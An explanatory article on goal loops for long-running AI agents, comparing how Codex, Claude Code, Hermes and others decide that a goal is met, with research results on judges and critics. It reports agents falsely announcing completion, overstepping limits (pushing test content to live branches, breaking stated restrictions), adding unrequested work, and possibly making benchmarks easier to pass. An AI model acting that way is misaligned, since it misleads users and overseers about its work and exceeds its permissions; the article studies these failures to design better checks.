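# How long-running AI agents decide that a goal is met: judge models, turn budgets and automatic pausing

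## How a goal loop works and where it came from

A goal loop is a control mechanism for AI agents that work on long tasks. The user states an objective once, and the software keeps giving the agent new turns until the objective is met, a limit is reached or something forces a pause. Several coding assistants and general-purpose agents added the feature in 2026, mostly under the command `/goal`. The difficult part is deciding after every turn whether the work is finished, which is usually also left to a language model.

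### The ordinary turn

An agent here is a language model that acts through tools. The model cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so it emits a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command". The surrounding software, called the harness, executes the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the result and picks its next step. The harness also keeps the state of the session and controls whether the model acts again.

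A turn is one stretch of this work, from the prompt that starts it to the moment the agent hands control back. It may include one tool call or a few hundred. A turn normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The harness then has nothing left to execute, so it shows the reply to the user and waits. Huawei's openJiuwen team calls this cycle of model and tools the inner loop in *openJiuwen* (2026), which describes an open-source harness. They say the loop can also end when it is interrupted or reaches a cap on the number of steps.

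The rule works for small jobs but is unreliable on long ones, because an agent can stop calling tools before it has finished. It writes a closing message when the job is done, but it may also write one after completing the first of five stages or when it has an encouraging number to report. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives an example in which the user wants a service's 95th-percentile response time (the time within which 95% of requests complete) below 120 milliseconds, and a change brings it from 180 down to 135. Under an ordinary prompt, the agent may well report the gain and stop there. The user then has to tell it to keep going, run the benchmark again or try the next likely fix. OpenAI lists such messages as the sign that a goal would help. They restart the agent but give it almost no new information.

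Letting the agent use its tools without asking permission does not solve this. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the documentation for the goal command in the coding agent Claude Code, explains that automatic approval removes prompts only within a turn, so a goal is still needed to remove the prompts between turns.

### One cycle, step by step

A goal loop puts a second loop around the first. The *openJiuwen* team call it the outer loop, and one complete run of the inner loop makes up one of its rounds. The details differ between products, but the cycle goes roughly like this:

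1. The harness stores the goal. Hermes Agent, an agent from Nous Research, keeps it in the session database, so the user can close the laptop and resume the next day with the goal still standing. Codex attaches it to the current thread, meaning one conversation with its files, commands and logs.
2. A turn runs. In Hermes and Claude Code, setting the goal starts the first turn at once, with the goal text as the prompt. Inside the turn nothing is unusual, and it ends with a reply that has no tool call.
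3. The harness obtains a verdict before it hands control back. Hermes and Claude Code send the question to a separate model call, the judge, while Codex leaves it to the working model.
4. The harness acts on the verdict. If work remains, it inserts a continuation prompt and the agent starts another turn. If the goal holds, the loop ends. If the agent cannot proceed, or a limit has run out, the loop halts and, in most designs, keeps the goal so that the user can resume it.

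The continuation prompt tells the agent to keep going. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes it as an ordinary user message that the harness adds to the end of the conversation, without changing the agent's standing instructions or tools. A real message from the user takes priority over it. Codex likewise starts a continuation only when the thread is idle and no user input is waiting.

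The Hermes documentation gives a small example. The user asks for four text files, one per turn, each containing its own number. In the first turn, the agent writes the first file and replies that it will do the others on the next turn, as specified. Without a goal, Hermes would have stopped there and waited for the user. Instead, the judge returns "continue" with the reason that three files remain, Hermes prints a counter reading 1/20, and a second turn starts. The same happens after the second and third files. After the fourth, the agent's reply lists all four files and the judge returns "done".

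That makes four turns but three automatic continuations, and the last counter on the screen reads 3/20. The difference is trivial here but matters more when comparing limits across products, since one may count every turn and another only the continuations. The example is artificial, because any current agent could write four such files in one turn if the wording of the goal allowed it. It shows how the loop works, but little about how well a judge performs when it is unclear whether the goal has been met.

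### The stopping rule

The *openJiuwen* team write the rule down formally. Let $t$ number the points at which the harness takes stock, which for present purposes means the end of each turn, and let $\mathcal{M}_t$ stand for everything the harness has available at that point: the conversation, the state of the goal, the resources used so far. A completion evaluator $\Phi_t$ maps that information to one of three verdicts:

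$$\Phi_t(\mathcal{M}_t) \in \{\text{continue}, \text{complete}, \text{blocked}\}$$

A second function, $g_{\text{cap}}(\mathcal{M}_t)$, equals 1 if the run has reached a hard limit on attempts, time or resources, and 0 otherwise. With $v_t$ for the verdict at point $t$ and $c_t$ for the value of this second function, the loop stops at

$$T = \min\{t : c_t = 1 \ \text{or} \ v_t \neq \text{continue}\}$$

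$T$ is the first turn at which a hard limit applies or the verdict is anything other than "continue". In the four-file example, the verdict is "continue" for the first three turns and "complete" at turn 4, and the limit never applies, so $T = 4$. If the limit took effect after three turns, $T$ would be 3, with three files on disk and a last verdict of "continue".

The paper defines the goal mode but does not test it separately. The harness as a whole resolved 82.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The team left detailed ablations to future work, so it is unclear how much the goal mode contributed to that score.

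The formula determines when the loop stops but not why. The harness has to record the reason, because what the user should do next depends on it. A goal that ended as complete needs a review of the result. One that hit its limit may need only a larger limit, and the work so far may be sound. Further turns on a blocked goal will probably be wasted until the user changes the objective or supplies what is missing. If the harness logs all of these as "stopped", a script that merges code when the loop ends will eventually merge unfinished work, such as half a migration.

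The agent can also meet the goal on the last turn that the limit allows, for example by writing the fourth file on that turn. If the harness checks the limit first and then skips the judge, it will record a finished job as having run out of turns. It is safer to get the judge's verdict first, then store both the verdict and whether the limit was reached.

In OpenAI's Codex, a goal's status can be active, paused, complete or budget-limited. OpenAI writes that reaching the budget "is not the same as completing the objective". When Codex reaches the budget, it should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any blockers, and name the next useful step. The model may mark a goal complete when the evidence supports it, but only the system can mark it budget-limited.

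Claude Code's documentation suggests that users limit a run by writing the limit into the condition, for example by adding "or stop after 20 turns". The judge then assesses that clause with the rest of the condition. Read literally, such a condition is met when the turns run out, even if the work is unfinished. Anthropic describes an "achieved" record for conditions that hold and a "failed" record for impossible ones, but no separate record for reaching the turn limit. Anyone who automates around such a goal should therefore check the work as well as the record.

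### From a Bash loop to a product feature

Mechanical restarting is about nine months older than the `/goal` command. The developer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, published the first statement of it and named it after the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. The software company Future AGI dates the post to 14 July 2025, and Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recalls Huntley presenting the technique at a meetup on 19 June. In its purest form the Ralph loop is one line for the Bash command shell:

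`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The colon is a command that always succeeds, so the loop never ends on its own. Each pass feeds the same prompt file to a fresh run of the agent, which learns about earlier runs only from the files they left, including a running to-do list. The loop doesn't test whether the work is complete, so Huntley judged that himself by watching the output. He described the product as under-baked, baked, or baked with "unspecified latent behaviours". In August 2025, Dex set a Ralph loop to bring a messy front-end codebase into line with a written standard. He checked on it after six hours, found the agent reporting that it had finished, and stopped it by hand.

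The technique could produce a great deal of software, but Huntley warned readers that they would sometimes wake up to code that no longer compiled. He said he would never use Ralph on an existing codebase. If a loop ran too long, the agent kept adding things nobody had asked for, which he called overbaking. Dex gives the example of support for post-quantum cryptography.

In December 2025 Anthropic released a Ralph plugin for Claude Code that used a stop hook, a script or prompt that the harness runs when the agent tries to end its turn and that can send the agent back to work. Dex was disappointed. He argued that the plugin treated Ralph as a way to "run forever", when the point was to cut the work into small pieces and give each one an empty context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once). His objection also applies to the later goal commands, because Hermes feeds its continuation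 prompts into the same session and a Codex goal stays in a single thread. Like Ralph, these products restart the agent, but they do so without an empty context window, and they add a completion test, which Ralph lacked.

OpenAI added a `/goal` command to Codex CLI, the command-line version of its agent, in version 0.128.0, released on 30 April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described the command that day as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. It ran until Codex evaluated the goal as complete or used up a token budget, and it worked mainly through two prompts that the harness injected at the end of a turn, one for continuing and one for the budget limit. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.13.0 (v2026.5.7)* (2026) announced a `/goal` command on 7 May. Nous Research credits the design to Eric Traut of the Codex team but describes its own implementation as independent.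 Anthropic added the command to Claude Code in version 2.1.139, released on 11 May. Its *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) presented the command as useful for "substantial work with a verifiable end state". Claude Code's command is a wrapper around a stop hook, the same kind of mechanism as the December plugin.

The designs were still changing. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, Codex 0.129.0, also released on 7 May, labelled goals experimental and removed a safeguard that had blocked the next continuation whenever a continuation turn made no tool call. OpenAI's guide to goals still describes that safeguard, so anyone who copies the design from the guide should check it against the release notes. *Codex CLI v0.133* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that two weeks later OpenAI declared the feature generally available and turned it on by default in the desktop app, the code-editor extension and the command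 line.

By August the idea had spread to other harnesses, including openJiuwen. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026) lists a 10 August change that lets Claude Code propose a completion condition, which the user can accept or decline.

### Stopping too early and running on

A goal loop can stop before the work is done or continue after it is. A judge causes the first error through a false accept, a verdict of "done" when something is still missing, and the second through a false reject, a verdict of "continue" when the goal is already met. Among the older methods, an ordinary turn is prone to stopping early because any closing message ends it, while a bare Ralph loop runs until somebody kills it.

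The hard limit on turns caps the damage from a false reject, but nothing inside the loop does the same for a false accept. After a false reject, the agent takes turns it doesn't need until the limit eventually stops it. With nothing left to do, it may start changing things that were already right, as overbaking shows. Nous Research advises users who notice a false accept to send a follow-up message or set a more precise goal, but this depends on someone checking the work, and people use goals largely so that they don't have to monitor the agent.

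Nous Research therefore wrote its judge's instructions to make false accepts rarer than false rejections. It publishes no rates for either error, so we can't tell whether the instructions achieve this. The preference seems right for unattended work. A stricter judge lets less unfinished work through, but it also keeps some agents running after they have met the goal, and a higher turn limit allows each of those mistakes to waste more turns. To reduce both errors at once, the judge needs a clearer condition or better evidence.

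## Choosing who decides that the work is finished

The verdict that the work is finished can come from the working agent, a separate call to the same model, or a different model. The choice affects what each verdict costs, how much information the judge has about the job and how likely the judge is to repeat the agent's mistakes. The products differ in which they use, and their documentation gives reasons but no measurements. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from two papers from autumn 2026, neither of which tested a `/goal` command.

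### The agent audits itself

Codex has no separate judge. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, and Codex uses it to decide what to do next and whether the task is complete. The model records its decision through a tool call, which *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) identifies as `update_goal`.

The continuation prompt is supposed to keep this audit strict. OpenAI requires the model to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output, and does not let it mark a goal complete because it believes the work is probably done. According to Vaughan, the agent must also turn the objective into concrete deliverables and write a checklist that ties each requirement to a piece of evidence. It may not accept a proxy. For example, if the goal is to port a module and update its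 documentation, passing tests don't show that the documentation was updated.

The main argument for this design is that the agent's context already includes the files it read, the commands that failed and the shortcuts it took. If evidence is missing, the agent can run a command to get it. There is also no second prompt to maintain and no second service that can go down. The audit still costs money because it uses tokens from the main model, which is usually the most expensive one in the system.

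The weakness is that only an instruction makes the agent judge its work strictly. OpenAI lets the user or the system pause, resume and clear a goal, but the agent decides when to mark it complete. If the agent misread the objective at the start, it will probably rely on the same misreading when it checks its work.

### A separate judge, or the same model asked again

In Claude Code, a fresh model decides whether the goal is met, rather than the one doing the work, which Anthropic says makes the decision independent. On the Claude API, the default judge is Haiku, Anthropic's small, fast model, and Anthropic says its cost is typically negligible compared with that of the main turns. The judge reads the condition and the conversation but has no tools. Users can choose another model, but the same setting applies to everything Claude Code does with its small model, including summarising conversations,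 so choosing a stronger judge makes those tasks cost more too.

OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building software agents, adds a judge for a similar reason. In goal mode, a second model checks the transcript for file contents, command output or test results that prove the objective is complete. The documentation advises developers to create a separate model instance for the judge, even if they reuse the same model. This keeps the judge's costs separate from the agent's and prevents the two from sharing callback state, but it doesn't make the judgement independent.

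*Goals*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework Mastra, gives an example that pairs a large worker, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a much smaller judge, GPT-5 mini. The developer must name a judge. If none is configured, the harness scores nothing and doesn't count runs against the limit. It is worth checking at startup that a judge exists, because a team that loses this setting in a deployment also loses its run limit.

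Other products use the agent's own model by default. *GoalLoop*, a plugin for the Strands Agents toolkit, builds a judge agent from the host agent's model, and Nous Research's Hermes judge falls back to the user's main model. This requires no second provider or configuration, and the judge gets a fresh prompt in which evaluation is its only task. But because it uses the same model, the judge may well miss the same problems the agent missed, and each evaluation is billed at the main model's price.

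Both products let the user change the judge model. Strands Agents recommends a cheaper model for cost-sensitive work, because every failed attempt starts another judge. Nous Research estimates the judge's output at roughly 200 tokens per turn and writes that "a cheap fast model is usually the right call", which seems slightly inconsistent with its own default.

| Product | Who decides by default | Cost | Context | Independence |
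|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The working agent | No extra call; the audit uses main-model tokens | The whole thread, plus tools | None |
| Claude Code | A small fast model (Haiku on the Claude API) | Typically negligible, according to Anthropic | The condition and the conversation | A different model in most set-ups |
| OpenHands | A judge model the developer supplies | One judge call after each run | The transcript, without the agent's system prompt | Depends on the model chosen |
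| Mastra | A judge model the developer must name | One judge call per candidate answer | The conversation | Depends on the model chosen |
| Hermes | The user's main model, in a separate call | About 200 output tokens per turn | The goal, the end of the final reply, live background processes | New prompt, same model |
| Strands | A judge agent built from the agent's model | One judge run per attempt | The agent's response | New prompt, same model |

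An agent that audits its own work has the most information about it but is the least independent judge. The separate judges in the table lack most of that information, and by default none of them inspects the files directly. A later section covers judges that can.

### How reliably agents report their own progress

Self-audit depends on a model assessing its own progress accurately. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to raise a customer's connection speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 but still called the tool that marks the task as done, and the harness stopped.

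To find out how common such errors are, the team used τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated telecom or retail customer. They instructed the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task. The agent could report that it still needed information, that it was ready to act, that it had changed something but not finished, or that nothing remained. To score a tag, the team replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and determined the true stage from the environment's state before looking at the tag. Whether the agent needs information or is ready to act can't be determined from the state, so either tag counted as correct before the first action.

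Eleven deployments (a model together with its serving configuration) ran all 114 telecom tasks. Four mostly ignored the instruction. Among those that followed it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at 90.6–99.4% of checkpoints before acting and 87.3–88.9% after completion, but at only 5.8–11.5% in between.

Most of the errors behind that middle figure would do no harm in a goal loop that relies on self-audit. On the five deployments that did worst mid-task, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, 82–90% of the well-formed wrong tags named an earlier stage, typically "ready to act" when the agent had already acted. A loop that read such a tag would correctly continue. The other 10–18% are dangerous because they announced completion too early. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, these premature announcements make up very roughly 8–17% of all mid-task reports, which is still far too high for an unattended loop that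 consults the agent after every turn.

Newer models had the opposite problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right at 74–100% of mid-task checkpoints but at only 48–64% after completion, and every wrong tag after completion named an earlier stage. The shift is clearest among OpenAI's models. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in that order, mid-task accuracy rose from 5.8% to 11.5%, 42.3% and 100%, while accuracy after completion fell from 88.9% to 87.3%, 67.5% and 48.1%. The figures for the last two models ignore a wrapper around their replies that the strict scoring rejected. In a goal loop, GPT-6 Astra's errors would almost all be false rejects of finished work.

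Some of this reluctance may come from the setting. On tasks that end by handing the customer to a human, GPT-6 Astra had 18 opportunities to report completion after the transfer and never did. On the other tasks, it had 42 opportunities to report completion before the customer gave some sign that the problem was solved, and again never did. The model may treat "completed" as meaning "the customer's issue is resolved", which is defensible, although Wang and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Claude Opus 5 reported correctly at 98.8% of finished checkpoints. So it would be a mistake to treat 48–64% as a fixed property of these models.

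The scripted tasks also let the team change what a model saw without changing the true state of the task. In one test, the agent had finished one step and another remained. The team then withdrew the tool for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle it. False completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments. The team note that a model may have meant "nothing remains for me to do" rather than "the user's task is finished". In a follow-up on eight deployments, the team tested the two changes separately, and each raised the rate of false completion reports.

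Coding agents meet this situation fairly often. A credential expires, the user denies a permission, or the last step belongs to a build server. The agent can do nothing more, even though the migration the user asked for hasn't been deployed. It seems sensible to have the harness detect lost tools and delegated steps itself, and to treat "complete" with suspicion in any turn where one occurred.

A judge built from the agent's own model can repeat the agent's mistake when given the same history. Wang and colleagues took cases in which a model had wrongly reported completion and asked it directly which stage the task had reached. All 820 follow-ups, across six deployments, gave the same wrong answer. When they deleted the earlier tag containing that answer from the history, no deployment answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time. These figures are not a general error rate, because the test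 included only cases the model had already got wrong.

These results may not apply directly to Codex. The agents produced a status tag as a side duty in a customer conversation, whereas Codex calls for a checklist with evidence for each requirement, which the study did not test. Most of the benchmark runs also had reasoning switched off or set to the lowest level available, but turning it on in the scripted tasks did not fix the tags. It changed mid-task accuracy by between −12.5 and +7.5 points on the four deployments where the team could verify the setting, while the gaps between mid-task and final accuracy were 52–88 points.

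### When the harness acts on the report

A wrong report of completion matters only if the harness uses it to decide when to stop. In 13 of the 17 frameworks that Wang and colleagues surveyed, a signal generated by the model controls whether the loop continues. Three others compute the decision from their own state, and the documentation of the last one was incomplete. The survey covered well-known frameworks rather than a random sample. Wang and colleagues also read the source code of OpenHands and found that its inner loop records a text reply without a tool call as "finished", even if the agent has stopped partway through the task. The OpenHands goal judge is meant to catch these cases.

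The team then compared stopping rules on two-step tasks in an environment that could check whether both steps had happened. They ran each rule 576 times across eight deployments. When the harness relied on the agent's stage tag, the agents completed 40.8% of the tasks. When it used the ordinary rule, which hands control back after any reply without a tool call, they completed 53.8%. The 13-point difference has a confidence interval of 7.1 to 19.4 points, but it varied widely across deployments, from a gain of 68 points to a loss of 25.

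The tag rule also ended the session whenever the tag was missing, which happened in 22.7% of runs. It is unclear from the study how much of the 13-point difference this explains, but goal loops don't have this problem. In Codex, if the model hasn't marked a goal complete, the goal stays active and the loop continues. Goal loops could still stop on a false claim of completion, but that error ended only 1.6% of runs in the study. Those tasks were short, though, and an agent has many more chances to make that error when a goal runs for fifty turns.

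In another configuration, the harness disregarded the agent's opinion, checked the state of the environment and sent the agent back to work until both steps were done. The agents completed 40.8% of the tasks with one version of the continuation prompt, no more than under the tag rule, and 81.1% with a version that added an instruction to use default values for missing information. The harness could detect exactly what was unfinished in both cases, but 59% of runs stalled under the first prompt.

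This comparison changes several things at once, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show which rules are better in general. It is still a useful warning to anyone about to spend a lot of time choosing a judge, because a correct decision to continue does little good if the next prompt leaves the agent waiting for an answer that nobody will give.

### Self-checks compared with a separate critic

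*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared self-checking with outside review on the same coding tasks. The study tested 17 designs on seven Chinese models from the Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax families. The tasks were 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and a subset of SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task three times per design.

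Five of the designs only added instructions at the start or reminders along the way, and their average effects were modest. Eight were completion gates. When the agent tried to finish, the harness sent it one more message, let it keep working, and accepted its next attempt to stop. Some gates asked the agent to reread its changes or to run them. The bluntest gate always told the agent that an automated check had found the task incomplete, even if the work was finished. The remaining four designs used a critic, a separate model that started with a fresh context, tested the result in the agent's own workspace, and sent its findings back so the agent could fix any problems.

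| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost relative to no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rereads its changes | +0.7 | +0.5 | Not stated in the summary results |
| Agent reruns its work, with an early trigger | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13× and 1.20× |
| Harness always rejects the first attempt to finish | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× and 1.48–1.56× |
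| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× and 1.00–1.04× |

Having the agent reread its work achieved almost nothing, so that kind of self-audit is probably not worth running. Making the agent run what it had built worked better, at least when the harness also triggered the check after 80% of the time limit, which left time for repairs. Zhang and colleagues recommend avoiding self-checks at completion altogether, which seems a little strong. In the second row of the table, a self-check on Terminal-Bench costs about as much as a critic and recovers at least half of the critic's gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the best rejection gate was nearly as accurate as the best critic, and its main drawback was its price.

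The unconditional rejections also suggest how agents respond to a false reject. After being told that the task was incomplete, agents typically took another 12–19 steps, and they changed files in 86–96% of those runs. Sometimes they found a real bug, but further work can also do harm. When a gentler gate asked Kimi K2.7 Code to recheck a web deployment, the agent pushed test content to the live branches, left it there and failed the task.

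The critic's advantage seems to come from testing cases that the agent had not tested. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote a COBOL program in Python and declared success after its own comparisons matched. The critic then tried a transaction that pushed a balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original's unsigned field leaves out, so the record had the wrong length. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed. In the run without a critic, it also declared success but failed.

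The critic in every case was Qwen3.7-Plus, which cost less per token than six of the seven models it reviewed, so a judge does not have to be stronger than the agent to be useful. The critic came from the same family as two of the models, including Qwen3.7-Max, which gained 10.7–19.0 points on Terminal-Bench but between −1.1 and +4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Kimi K2.7 Code showed the reverse pattern. It gained up to 20.7 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost points on Terminal-Bench under one critic design.

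#### How much the critic should read

Giving a critic more context did not always improve results. Two of the critic designs received only the task and the agent's changes. The other two also received the agent's full trajectory, with its reasoning, messages and actions. On Terminal-Bench, the gains were 8.4 and 9.5 points with the trajectory and 5.9 and 6.9 without it. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest gain, 6.6 points, came from a critic that saw only the task and the changes. Adding the trajectory to that critic reduced the gain to 3.9 points.

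The team also had people compare 18 visual and interactive products, such as games and dashboards, with versions made without verification. Products checked by critics that saw only the changes had an average net preference of 21.2 points, against 13.2 for those checked by critics that saw the trajectory. One model, Qwen3.8-Max, accounts for much of both averages. With the changes-only critic it scored 82.8, while the other six models scored between 7.6 and 12.9.

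Reading the trajectory raised the critic's cost by 29–43% on the two coding benchmarks, so Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default. The results are plausibly mixed because the trajectory helps the critic see where to look but also exposes it to the agent's own account of why everything is fine, though the experiment doesn't test this. If this explanation is right, it is a problem for goal judges, which read little besides that account.

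#### A critic is not yet a judge

The results don't transfer directly to the judge in a goal loop, because this critic had a different job. It returned findings for repair, and in the standard design the harness accepted the agent's next delivery without another review. The team measured the quality of the final work, not how often the critic was right to call something done. Wrong verdicts also do more harm in a goal loop than they did here. If this critic wrongly approved a broken program, the run scored as it would have without a critic, and if it wrongly objected to a sound one, the damage was limited to one revision.

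The team's test of repeated reviews on Terminal-Bench comes closest to a loop. Accuracy rose from 62.7% with one round to 65.6% with up to two and 66.1% with up to four, while the cost per attempt rose from $0.47 to $0.61 and $0.77. Most of the improvement came with the second round, though it didn't help every model. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, but Kimi K2.7 Code fell from 60.7% to 58.3%. When four critics reviewed the same delivery in a single round, accuracy reached 65.8% at $0.62 per attempt, which was less than the cost of up to four rounds because the agent had to revise its work only once.

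The critic could also run programs, which the judges in Claude Code and Hermes cannot do. A judge that only reads could not have discovered the COBOL bug unless the agent had happened to print it. The measured gains are therefore evidence for using a separate reviewer with access to the work, but much weaker evidence for using a small model that reads a transcript.

### When self-audit is enough

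Self-audit seems acceptable when the completion condition depends on the result of a command, the agent has to run that command, and somebody will check the outcome soon. The newest models in the progress study rarely announced completion too early, at least in that setting. An audit that runs the work is clearly better than one that rereads it.

Letting a model decide that its own work is finished is harder to defend for open-ended deliverables, such as a report or an analysis, where no command can check whether the work is done. The research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models doing research tasks preferred their own output to better human work. Choosing between two pieces of work is different from deciding whether one of them is finished, but if a model ranks its own weaker report above a better one, there is reason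 to doubt its judgment that the report is good enough to stop.

The same finding and the 820 repeated errors are reasons not to use the agent's own model as the judge. A different model is the safer default for unattended work, and the evidence on critics suggests that a cheap model is good enough if it can test the work itself. Users of Hermes and Strands have to make that change themselves, which takes a few lines of configuration and will usually lower the bill.

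The effect of changing the model alone is unknown, because the critic also had a fresh context and much more detailed instructions than the self-checking agent, and Zhang and colleagues did not vary these differences one at a time. They also never had a model act as critic of its own work. Neither paper compared a Codex-style audit, with its checklist of evidence, to a separate judge in the same loop. A team with saved runs whose true outcomes it knows can partly test the effect of the model with little effort, by giving the same transcripts and judge prompt to the agent's own model and to another one, and counting how often each accepts unfinished work.

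## Writing a completion condition that can be checked

A better judge doesn't help much if the goal is vague, because the judge can only compare the work with what the user asked for. Nous Research warns that a vague goal "makes for vague judging". A vague goal also weakens the other safeguards, since a turn limit stops the work at an arbitrary point and a reviewer with full access to the files has nothing definite to look for.

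In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred one kind of information at a time in the descriptions of 48 adapted tasks, then ran every version on all pairings of five models and four harnesses. With the full description, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs. Without the final goal or deliverable, completion fell to 13.8%. Without the restrictions on what the agent was allowed to do, completion stayed at 77.5%, but every completed run broke those restrictions, so the success rate was zero.

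That zero is partly due to the study's design, because the tasks included tools that reached protected data and the agents had no way to know that these were off limits. But a user who forgets to write down a restriction creates much the same situation, and the omission is hard to notice. Some agents asked for the missing goal, and Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%. For missing restrictions, the estimate rises only from zero to 3.2%, because the agents rarely asked. The study didn't use goal loops, but a judge given only the incomplete description would also have had no reason to reject those runs.

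### What the products ask for

OpenAI recommends six elements for a Codex goal, and Anthropic recommends three for Claude Code. Hermes adapts five of OpenAI's elements into an optional completion contract with named fields. The last two columns below describe Hermes, except for the iteration policy, which only OpenAI recommends.

| Element | Recommended for | In the agent's prompt | In the judge's prompt |
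|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: what must be true at the end | All three | The target for the next step | The state to judge |
| Verification: the test, command or artifact that proves it | All three | Satisfy this and show the evidence before claiming completion | Return "done" only if the reply contains concrete evidence |
| Constraints: what must not change or get worse | All three | Do not violate these | A violation rules out "done" |
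| Boundaries: the files, tools and systems in scope | Codex, Hermes | Stay inside them | Listed, but with no rule of their own |
| Iteration policy: how to choose the next attempt | Codex | What to record and try next | No counterpart |
| Stop condition: when to give up and ask | Codex, Hermes | Report the problem and stop | Grounds for a "blocked" verdict |

Only Hermes stores these as separate fields. In Codex and Claude Code, they are sentences in a single goal text, which Claude Code limits to 4,000 characters.

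The verification field probably matters most, because it changes what evidence the judge accepts. A bare Hermes goal can end when the agent's reply explicitly confirms completion, but a goal with a verification field needs a command result, a file excerpt or test output.

Anthropic advises writing a condition that the agent's own output can demonstrate, since Claude Code's judge cannot run commands or open files. "All tests in `test/auth` pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the result appears in the conversation. Constraints need evidence too, which users can easily overlook. Anthropic suggests constraints such as "no other test file is modified", but the judge can't check this unless the agent prints a list of changed files, so it helps to ask for that list in the condition. Some harnesses can also enforce a condition by running a shell command themselves, which a later section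 covers.

### From "improve performance" to a checkable goal

OpenAI gives "Improve performance" as an example of a weak goal. It includes no quantity, test or finishing point, so a judge could justify stopping after the first turn or continuing after the fiftieth. An agent that makes one page 2% faster has met the goal, but one that has doubled the speed of everything could still find something to improve.

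The stronger version asks for a p95 (95th-percentile) latency below 120 milliseconds on the checkout benchmark, with the correctness tests still passing. This is enough to settle three cases that the weak goal leaves open:

- **The benchmark falls from 180 to 135 ms.** The verdict is "continue". The improvement is real, but the target is still 15 ms away.
- **The benchmark falls below 120 ms, but correctness tests fail.** The verdict is again "continue", and the reason should name the failing tests so that the agent doesn't spend the next turn on speed.
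- **The benchmark will not run.** The goal is not met, however fast the code looks. If the agent can repair the benchmark within its permissions, the verdict is "continue". If it needs a credential or a server that only the user can supply, the verdict is "blocked".

OpenAI's fullest version also limits the agent to the checkout service, the benchmark fixtures and related tests. After each attempt, the agent must record what changed, what the benchmark showed and what to try next. If it gets stuck, it must report the approaches it tried and the input it needs.

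This version still has two gaps. Permission to "use" the fixtures and tests could be read as permission to edit them, and an agent could then reach 120 ms by making the benchmark easier. Latency also varies between runs, so an agent hovering near the target could repeat the benchmark until it happened to get 119. OpenAI does advise users to say how the agent should handle a flaky benchmark, but the example doesn't do so. In Hermes's format, a tighter version might read:

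```
/goal Reduce p95 checkout latency below 120 ms
verify: three consecutive benchmark runs below 120 ms, then a full pass of the correctness suite; show all the output
constraints: leave the benchmark, its fixtures and the existing tests unchanged; list every changed file
boundaries: edit only the checkout service
stop when: the benchmark cannot run, or the fix lies outside the checkout service
```

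With this boundary, the agent will stop without fixing the delay if it comes from a shared database library. OpenAI similarly warns that "Fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the fault is in an upstream dependency. For an unattended run, a blocked goal still seems better than an unexpected edit to a library that other teams use.

### How much to specify

The security firm Trail of Bits used Codex goals to look for bugs in heavily audited open-source software, in a joint project with OpenAI. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that goals failed both when they were too vague and when they were too specific. "Find bugs in [X]" was one of the worst goals the firm's engineers saw. The agent couldn't tell when it was done, so it kept running and reported bugs with no real-world impact. But when the engineers gave it the exact root cause of a known bug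 and asked for variants, it found nothing. After they cut the description to one sentence about the class of bug, the agent's findings led them to report nine bugs, three of which the maintainers had fixed by the time the firm published its account.

The firm advises defining the outcome in as much detail as necessary and saying almost nothing about the method. For example, telling the agent to "use fuzzing" (testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs) is acceptable, but telling it to build a new fuzzing harness is not, because the existing one may be just as good. This advice is based on field experience without a controlled comparison, and it comes from bug hunting, where most of the benefit comes from letting the agent search freely. The method may matter a lot in a migration, for instance if the old system has to stay online throughout.

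A goal should also have only one thing to maximise. When Trail of Bits asked for both bugs and high test coverage in the compression library zlib, the agent pursued coverage and did poorly at finding vulnerabilities. The engineers got better results by having Codex pick the five most promising attack surfaces, giving each its own goal, and adding one session to explore the rest of the code. The latency goal mentions both speed and correctness but doesn't have this problem, because the correctness tests either pass or fail, which leaves only speed to maximise.

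### Adding criteria while the loop runs

Users often discover a missing requirement after the agent has started. In Hermes, `/subgoal` followed by some text adds a numbered criterion without restarting the loop. A user who asked the agent to fix failing tests might also require a regression test for the bug it has just patched. The new criterion goes into the next continuation prompt and the judge's prompt, and the judge may return "done" only when the original goal and every subgoal are met. Subgoals persist through a break in the session, but setting a new goal deletes them.

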